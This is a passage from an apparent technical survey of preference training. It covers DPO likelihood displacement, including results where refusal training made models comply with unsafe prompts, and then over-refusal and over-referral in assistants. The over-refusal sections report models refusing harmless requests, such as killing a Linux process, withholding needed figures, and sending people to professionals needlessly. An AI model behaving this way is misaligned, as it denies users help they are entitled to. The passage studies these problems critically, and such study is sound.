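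This happens because a model scores each token $z$ by taking the inner product of the token's vector $W_z$ with the model's internal state. Razin and colleagues show that, apart from a term common to all other tokens, training on a pair of one-token responses changes the log-probability of $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_c-W_r\rangle$, where $c$ is the chosen token and $r$ the rejected one. When $c$ and $r$ are near-synonyms, most of their shared meaning cancels in the difference, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. In the toy model the difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which has the same sign as the coefficient of "Yes".

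For longer answers, they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,\,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, the researchers selected groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, at five score levels and trained on each group separately. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two texts, which earlier researchers had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor of displacement.

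### Training to refuse made models comply

The refusal experiment shows how displacement can affect safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other answers and used a small reward model to break ties. They then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs, with refusal as the only goal.

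DPO reduced refusal rates on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of these prompts, so for over 70% of them the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers caused the same problem.

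When the data was filtered to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on human-labelled pairs from a varied set of models caused no displacement.

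The experiment used small models and a narrow task, and DPO often improves general instruction-following, so Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is usually benign in that more general setting. It is less likely to be benign in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

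*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an unlikely answer mostly raises the probability of whatever was already most likely. Lost probability therefore does not always go to opposite answers. GRPO also pushes down unlikely answers, so the risk is not unique to DPO.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results rise and then fall as PPO's do. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same gap. IPO's squared loss aims for a fixed gap, while SLiC's loss drops to zero once the gap is large enough. They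 ran each method at seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With a small β, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao's formula for PPO, $d\,(a-b\log d)$, fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The 1B model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Penalising length did not remove the problem.

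When a separate reward model overrates an unfamiliar answer, the error affects the policy only if the policy finds that answer. In DPO, the implicit reward is a ratio of probabilities, so overrating an unfamiliar answer directly makes the policy more likely to produce it. This problem is hard to detect from training statistics, because within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate.

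Rafailov and colleagues also found that quality at first improved while the chosen answers became less likely. Some fall is expected if SFT has already fitted the reference model to the chosen answers, because almost any change to the policy then lowers their average log-probability. A fall is therefore a reason to check the policy's new answers, but does not by itself prove harm.

### Stale pairs

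PPO and GRPO penalise bad answers that the current policy has generated. Once an answer becomes rare, the policy seldom samples it, so training largely stops lowering its probability. DPO keeps lowering the probability of a stored rejected answer even if the policy no longer produces it.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three consequences: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing rejected answers, and dispersion of probability to answers outside the data. They treat the loss as a function of the two probabilities and find that its slope for the rejected answer is larger than its slope for the chosen one by the ratio

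$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

At probabilities of 20% and 0.2%, the ratio is 100. This overstates the imbalance in real training, because training changes the model's parameters and gives the gradients of the two log-probabilities equal weight. Still, in a small simulated model, the chosen answers gained probability at first but later lost it, and unseen answers gained probability.

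Yan and colleagues then varied where the pairs came from. They trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using either the model's own answers or outside ones. The outside chosen answers were dataset solutions, and the outside rejected answers were Qwen1.5-7B's attempts. The table shows the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B model | 33B model |
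|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Other model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Other model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

DPO worked best at both model sizes when the chosen and rejected answers both came from the model itself. Rejected answers from outside clearly hurt the 13B model, but the 33B model still improved slightly when both answers came from outside.

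Stale pairs also weaken DPO's built-in restraint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around a gap of zero. For DPO this gives

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}+\frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}.$$

The middle term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term has on average the same effect as a KL penalty. When they come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy stays close to that model. Once the policy has moved further away, the squared term can lower the probability of both stored answers and so raise the probability of answers that nobody compared.

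Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by $w_\theta(x,y_c)\,w_\theta(x,y_r)$, with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. This is importance sampling, which reweights old samples to approximate samples from the current policy. If both answers have become half as likely, the pair counts a quarter as much. In summarisation tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and β at 0.01, most other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the reweighted version maintained its quality. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the reweighted version's answers beat the dataset's chosen ones in 74.0% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO.

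Part of this benefit comes from automatic early stopping, because the weights shrink as the stored answers become less likely. Reweighting also cannot add judgements on answers missing from the data.

### When does DPO match reward-based training?

The ideal policy for a given reward satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

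Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and reward-based training pursue the same objective only if, for every pair, the ideal policy under reward-based training makes the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model assigns the rejected answer 100 times the probability of the chosen one, and the chosen answer's reward is one point higher. At β = 1, the rejected answer is still 37 times as likely under the ideal policy. At β = 0.1, the chosen answer is about 220 times as likely.

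A developer can use the inequality to tell when the ideal policy shared by DPO and reward-based training will agree with the raters, but it does not really separate the two methods. With complete data that follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's best policy satisfies the same equation whichever answer comes out ahead, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reward-based training can also end up favouring the rejected answer.

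In practice, DPO and RLHF give different results because preference data cover few answers and models have limited capacity. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses the effect of limited capacity. DPO's derivation assumes that every possible reward function has a policy that matches it exactly, but a real network may not be able to represent that policy.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a policy can get stuck while it still favours the rejected answer. The factor that scales DPO's gradient starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training reduces the rejected answer's lead. When that lead has fallen from 100 to 1 to 2 to 1, the factor is down to 0.02 at β = 1 but only to 0.40 at β = 0.1. Small values of β therefore make the policy less likely to get stuck, but they increase over-optimisation.

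### Repairs and current practice

Fresh sampling addresses staleness, and Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments in which online training still over-optimised, but less than offline training did. Fresh sampling alone does not prevent displacement. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the same models that DPO then trained, and they caused displacement because the two answers in each pair were so similar. Olmo 3 avoids that similarity by pairing a large model's answers with a much smaller model's, but these answers come from outside the model being trained, so the goals of using fresh samples and using dissimilar answers can conflict.

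Adding an SFT term to DPO keeps the chosen answers' probability from falling, but the model can still lose other abilities. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on financial-filing tasks using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The chosen answers' likelihood stayed nearly flat, and at least 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy hardly changed on extracting facts but fell by 30 points on sorting queries into five categories, a task the preference data did not cover. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so the cause of the loss remains unclear. In Nguyen's dialogue test, DPO with an SFT term won 66.5% of comparisons, fewer than plain DPO.

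Weakening the push against rejected answers too much can also hurt performance. When Yan and colleagues gave rejected answers a smaller β, results improved up to a point and then got worse. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing against rejected answers may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar prompts.

Other fixes change the margin or the divergence. Yang and colleagues require a larger margin, especially for pairs to which the reference model assigns low probability. With their method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% with DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence with a penalty that in effect doubles an answer's β when its probability halves. They trained the same Llama model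 on Reddit summaries for up to four passes through the data. DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 34.7% after four, while their method's stayed near 51%, barely better than the starting model.

No variant has clearly replaced plain DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions at 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. DPO averaged 49.8%, while DPOP, which adds a penalty against displacement, averaged 53.6%. With five runs per version, no gain, including DPOP's, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

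These failures persist in 2026, though not in every run. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks. One improved scores on the airline, retail and banking tasks, while another reduced the banking score to 0.01. An increase in the chosen answers' likelihood relative to the reference model was a better guide to good checkpoints than the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models of 4 to 27 billion parameters for formal reasoning, DPO beat SFT on every family of problems, mainly by making correct solutions more consistent. At 4B, 7,213 problems were solved at least once by both the DPO and SFT models, 25 only by DPO and 8 only by SFT.

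## Why do trained assistants refuse harmless requests?

In 2023, Meta's chat model Llama 2 could refuse to tell a user how to kill a Linux process. "Killing" a process is the ordinary term for stopping a running program. Llama 2 declined to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being" and called it unethical to end any process or life form. Lambert uses this answer to illustrate over-refusal, or declining a harmless request. Later that year, Claude 2.1 gave a similar apology when a user asked how to kill all Python processes on a server.

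Unlike padding or flattery, refusal is a behaviour that developers reward on purpose when a request is dangerous. Over-refusal occurs when that behaviour spreads to harmless requests.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten ways in which a safe question can resemble a dangerous one. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), a figure of speech such as killing time, or a harmless target such as weeds. Others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. To detect models that answer everything, it also includes 200 dangerous questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process.

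The researchers read every answer and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but also answers.

| Model | Safe questions, full refusal | Safe questions, partial refusal | Unsafe questions, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
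| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Llama 2's original system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, more than doubled the model's full refusals of safe questions without changing its parameters. GPT-4 refused about as many dangerous questions as Llama 2 but far fewer safe ones, so a model can be cautious without refusing this many harmless requests.

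Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the writing of harmless prompts that might trigger a refusal. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each request as five harmless ones. A request about killing a person might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. The researchers still kept a prompt that failed the vote if another model's answer to it was safe.

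The resulting dataset contained 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Newer models usually refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

OR-Bench's large scale makes its labels less certain. Cui and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the prompts that passed moderation were toxic. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) later checked OR-Bench prompts with a different judge model, which labelled around 20% as harmful. If that judge is right, the ideal refusal rate on OR-Bench is well above zero.

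### How far have refusals fallen?

Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that current models rarely refuse the prompts in older over-refusal tests. In August 2026, Jordan ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, among them XSTest and OR-Bench.

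The remaining refusals were partly random. Jordan retried each refused prompt four more times on the same model, excluding the openly harmful prompts but keeping controversial requests as well as harmless ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts got a refusal on some attempts and an answer on others. Jordan also logged separately the requests that a provider's safety classifier had blocked. Users see these blocks as refusals too, but they don't come from the language model's own fine-tuning.

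Biology is an exception to the general decline in refusals of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tried 12 benign biology prompts five times each and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1% across all 36 of the benchmark's prompts, including those outside the benign group. Twelve prompts are a small sample, but refusal rates differ widely between developers.

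Open models also vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues took dangerous requests and replaced the phrases that made them dangerous with harmless ones, in up to 60 languages. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% of the harmless versions in one set and 45% in another, while Gemma-4-31B refused 3% and 8%. Some of these refusals may be justified, since human safety experts agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels in a sample.

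### Harmless words in harmful training requests

Röttger and colleagues attributed false refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspected that such words had appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. Meta had not published the training data, so they could not check this.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by controlling the training data. A request for help making a fake testimonial video has a harmful intent, but parts of it, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", are harmless. Fine-tuning a model to refuse the whole request can teach it to associate refusal with these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers. To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm.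 For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that no longer had its original safety training. Before fine-tuning, it refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary harmless examples made up 80% of the loss weight, it still refused 71%. Rewording the cleaned requests to share progressively less with the training data lowered this to 45%. The decline is good evidence that similarity to harmful training requests makes refusal more likely.

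Similarity to harmful requests cannot be the whole explanation. In another run, the Llama model was trained on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 general instructions paired with helpful answers. It then refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with harmful requests, so it had apparently learned to refuse almost anything. Replacing the 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones built from the triggers reduced the refusal rate on these problems to 1%.

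| Llama 3 model, share refused | Before training | With general harmless data | With trigger-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General user requests (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The trigger-based examples reduced refusals on every test, but never to their starting level. The model also complied with more of the harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, 8.0% instead of 1.4%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can miscount them. In the XSTest study, a keyword search counted GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal.

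### Too few examples near the boundary

A developer can also train a model on harmless requests that resemble the ones it should refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training only on refusals of harmful political prompts raised the refusal rate on such prompts from 9% to 85%. It also raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%, even though the training prompts covered a single topic.

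The researchers then rewrote each harmful training prompt as both a paraphrase to refuse and a harmless request on the same subject. Adding these rewrites to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2% on 1,539 held-out pairs, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. If the model had simply become more willing to answer, it would have refused far fewer of the harmful prompts.

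The source of the helpful answers also mattered. XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when another model's answers to harmless prompts were replaced with Qwen3-8B's own verified answers. The datasets in these comparisons were not perfectly matched, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

### When refusing is the safest way to score

Reinforcement learning can cause over-refusal without any example refusals, if the reward measures only safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, trained models with GRPO and the reward

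$$r(y)=1-\max_c s_c(y),$$

where $s_c(y)$ is a moderation tool's risk score for answer $y$ in category $c$. A polite refusal contains nothing risky and scores close to 1 on every prompt. A useful answer can do no better, and it scores worse if the tool finds any risk in it.

GRPO can turn a trivial difference in score into a large update. Suppose that for a harmless question, three refusals score 0.99 and one helpful answer scores 0.97. Each refusal then has an advantage of 0.58, and the helpful answer has an advantage of −1.73. The update would be the same size if the helpful answer had scored 0.50.

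With the safety-only reward, the trained Qwen3-8B refused 36.1% of XSTest's safe questions. Kim and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward whenever the model refused a prompt that a judge considered safe. False refusals fell to 32.0%, which the researchers call a modest gain, and correct refusals barely changed, from 92.7% to 92.0%.

One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. These runs sampled four answers per prompt. If the model refuses a safe prompt 90% of the time, all four answers are refusals in about 66% of groups. Each answer then loses the same 0.3, so the penalty cancels out. A penalty therefore works best on a model that still answers such prompts fairly often. Whether it does can depend on the SFT stage. In a separate test, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 98% of the safe questions after SFT on refusals alone.

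### Competing rewards

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded a model's final answer for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on ordinary, harmless ones. A model that refused everything would therefore miss half of the available rewards. The helpfulness reward was the average of scores from a reward model and a language-model judge.

Kim and Kumar also rewarded the model for harmful content in the reasoning it writes before answering a harmful prompt. They had examined four open models and found that the models' reasoning rarely explored dangerous interpretations of a request. When it did, the final answer also tended to be less safe. They argue that a model needs to think through the dangerous interpretation and still give a safe answer, because this helps it tell a harmful request from one that only looks harmful.

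In the first version, the trainer used GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with eight attempts per prompt. It added the reasoning and safety rewards together and applied the sum to every token. Answer safety soon levelled off near its maximum, because making the answers safe was much easier than making the reasoning less harmful. Once all eight answers to a prompt are equally safe, the safety reward no longer affects their relative scores, so the update depends only on the reasoning reward.

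The model's reasoning kept growing more harmful, far beyond what the method needed. This happened even on harmless prompts, where its answers also became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to a shared KL budget. A single policy serves both harmful and harmless prompts, so movement towards harmful reasoning uses up some of the KL divergence the penalty allows and leaves less for improving helpful answers. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from ordinary spillover between prompts. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and shared parameters could spread the harmful reasoning to harmless prompts even without a KL limit.

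The researchers first tried to restore the balance by skipping attempts whose answers were already as safe as possible, which concentrated training on the unsafe answers. Because unsafe answers usually followed harmful reasoning, correcting them made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what the researchers intended. Helpfulness on harmless prompts still fell.

Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately worked. On harmful prompts, reasoning tokens received only the reasoning reward and answer tokens only the safety reward, with separate means and standard deviations. The trainer also skipped any attempt whose answer had an advantage of zero. The reasoning became more harmful without escalating uncontrollably, and the answers stayed safe.

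The final model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless prompts. Training on the final outcome alone gave 0.892, and adding the rewards together gave 0.910. The measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, which slightly favours uneven performance. A model with 100% safety and 80% compliance would score 0.906, more than one with 90% on both. The gains are therefore weaker evidence of a better balance than they appear.

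### What SFT followed by DPO did

Neuwinger and colleagues used the harmless counterparts of harmful requests for training as well as testing. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on refusals, helpful answers to benign requests and general instructions. Then they ran DPO on preference pairs sampled from each fine-tuned model. The table shows each model before this training, after SFT and after DPO.

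| Model | Multilingual attacks that succeeded | Harmless multilingual requests refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 45.6% → 38.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |

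SFT raised refusals of harmless multilingual requests in three of the four models, and DPO then lowered them in all four. These DPO runs kept attack success low, unlike the ones that made models comply with unsafe prompts. Olmo still ended up refusing seven times as many harmless requests as it had at the start.

DPO increased refusals for Apertus 8B and Olmo on OR-Bench, although it reduced them on the researchers' own test. That test uses the same kind of templates as the training data, so part of the improvement may not carry over to requests phrased in other ways.

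### From refusal to the safest useful answer

All these methods try to draw the line between answering and refusing more accurately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach from OpenAI, which judges the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI used it in GPT-5.

An assistant trained to either comply or refuse can refuse a request because of its wording. In one test, researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way, for the current, wire length and battery needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material at a distance. It answered fully when the question was phrased as an engineering problem. It flatly refused when the phrasing was slightly more suspicious, although the information was equally risky in both cases.

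Under the new method, SFT teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model won't give details.

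Suppose the reward is helpfulness $h$ multiplied by safety $s$. For a risky question, a detailed answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.2$ gets 0.18, a general overview with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ gets 0.6, and a bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ gets 0.1. A reward for safety alone would score the overview and the refusal equally. On a harmless question, every answer should have $s=1$, so the most helpful one gets the highest reward. But if the safety grader mistakenly gave the detailed answer $s=0.5$, its reward would drop to 0.45, and the general overview would score higher.

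OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that sought or resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The new criterion is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It should still refuse a user who states a clear intention to cause harm.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the others. It was also more helpful, but the researchers scored helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe, so the two models' helpfulness averages cover somewhat different sets of answers.

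A safe completion can still be overcautious. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question was phrased neutrally. It offered a checklist for equipment suppliers and advised working under a licensed pyrotechnician, but a professional who needed the calculation would still not get it. A fall in explicit refusals can therefore overstate how much more help people get. Polite replies like this still have some value. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative or redirecting replies.

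OpenAI's published principles now treat refusal as an exception that needs a reason. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it meant the document to cover every reason for which its models should refuse, and endorsed letting people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". Under the October 2025 version, models should follow instructions except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe completion (OpenAI, 2025). These are statements of intent, and a model can still misjudge which requests belong in those categories.

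### Developers' choices or the algorithm?

Lambert argues that developers' guidelines for collecting data set the balance between safety and other abilities, so it is inaccurate to blame over-refusal on the training methods used to apply those guidelines. System prompts and separate safety filters added to the problem in deployed products.

Much of the evidence supports this. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without retraining. Mistral told users that its 7B model was intentionally unmoderated, and the model refused almost no safe questions and few dangerous ones. López-Ávila and colleagues raised and lowered the rate of false refusals by changing the training examples. Later models refuse less, which also fits Lambert's account that the industry settled on a narrower set of harms.

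But a developer's decision to be cautious, which can explain many refusals of borderline requests, doesn't explain why a model refuses to help kill a Linux process. That mistake comes from how the model generalised from its examples. Lambert partly allows for this, noting that final models vary from what their developers intended. The training procedure can also make a difference, even with the same data and reward models. Kim and Kumar got better results by applying the safety reward only to the answer's tokens, but their improvement was small compared with the 72-point rise in false refusals that López-Ávila and colleagues produced by training on refusals alone. On present evidence, the choice of examples and rewards matters more than the choice of algorithm.

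## Do assistants send people to professionals too often, and does training cause it?

GPT-5's advice to work under a licensed pyrotechnician is an example of a referral to a professional. Advice of this sort can accompany a useful answer or take its place, and it is easy to confuse with other cautious habits. If a user asks how long a mild cold usually lasts, a cautious assistant might give any of these:

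- a refusal, which declines to answer
- a disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", which states the assistant's limits but sends the user nowhere
- an added referral, which answers the question and also suggests seeing a doctor
- a substitute referral, which suggests seeing a doctor and leaves the question unanswered

A referral, whether added to an answer or given instead of one, is over-referral only if the assistant could have answered and the case did not call for a professional. Researchers therefore need cases in which somebody has judged whether the person needs a professional to measure it. The share of answers that contain a referral is not enough, because it includes both needed and needless referrals. An assistant that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would over-refer everyone else.

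The measurements below all come from health questions, many of them about mental health, and may not carry over to legal or financial advice.

### Referrals in 35,055 answers

The largest count comes from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 models from eight developers on 19 short mental-health cases. Each case had three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each version came with an open question, such as "What would you recommend for me?", or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. Every model answered each combination three times, and a language model judged the answers.

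Overall, 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional, and 11% contained a disclaimer. The referral rate was 95% for caregivers and patients but 66% for clinicians, and all 41 models referred clinicians less often. Part of this gap may come from how the questions were worded. In the 17 cases that involved a disorder, the clinician's version always named the diagnosis, but the patient's version named it in only seven. A model that has to guess the condition has more reason to suggest an assessment.

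The answers listed about 14 treatments or other resources on average, so most referrals evidently came with substantive advice. Since 17 of the 19 people had a condition that might need treatment, a high overall referral rate is not evidence of over-referral.

The other two cases are more informative. Flathers and colleagues included them as controls, for which the reasonable answer was no formal treatment. In one, a person feels stressed and a bit low two weeks into a new job but sleeps and eats well and is already settling in. In the other, a person who lost their spouse three weeks ago is grieving but coping from day to day. The table shows how often the models advised consulting a professional, combining the three versions of each case.

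| Question | Mild stress | Bereavement | All 19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 53.1% | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Medication | 78.3% | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| Therapy | 61.8% | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Procedures | 75.3% | 79.1% | 86.9% |
| Apps | 53.1% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| All questions | 64.3% | 79.2% | 85.4% |

The 53.1% for mild stress on the open question is the clearest sign of over-referral, because nobody had asked about treatment. A person who asks about medication may well need to speak to a prescriber. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated lists of possible treatments for the same cases, and doing nothing came first or tied for first in 93% of the ratings for mild stress. The bereavement figure is harder to interpret, because the same models rated supportive therapy above no therapy, and some clinicians might agree.

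The true rates may be lower than the table suggests. In a validation sample, human coders found a referral in 74% of answers and the judge found one in 85%. The coders often disagreed about what counted as a referral. The published rates also don't show how many answers advised seeing a professional only if the stress persisted, which would be sensible advice.

A referral can also take the place of part of an answer. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. On the open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When the question was about medication, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79% of answers. So the models could match the drug to a patient's own description, but they usually left it out unless the patient asked about drugs. Of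 the 265 answers that mentioned it to patients or caregivers, 191 brought up a prescriber and 4 gave a dose.

### Why disclaimers fell and referrals did not

These figures seem to conflict with a well-known finding that medical caution has almost vanished from chatbots. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

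The studies counted different things, so their results do not conflict. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional and deliberately excluded advice to consult a physician. They therefore counted an answer that ended "please see your doctor" as having no disclaimer. Their study shows that models stopped describing their own limits, but it did not measure how often models referred people to professionals.

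Flathers and colleagues recorded the two habits separately and found that they did not always occur together. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of five developers.

| Model | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a referral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.4% | 80.7% |
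| Grok 4.3 | 47.4% | 97.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.9% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 84.9% |

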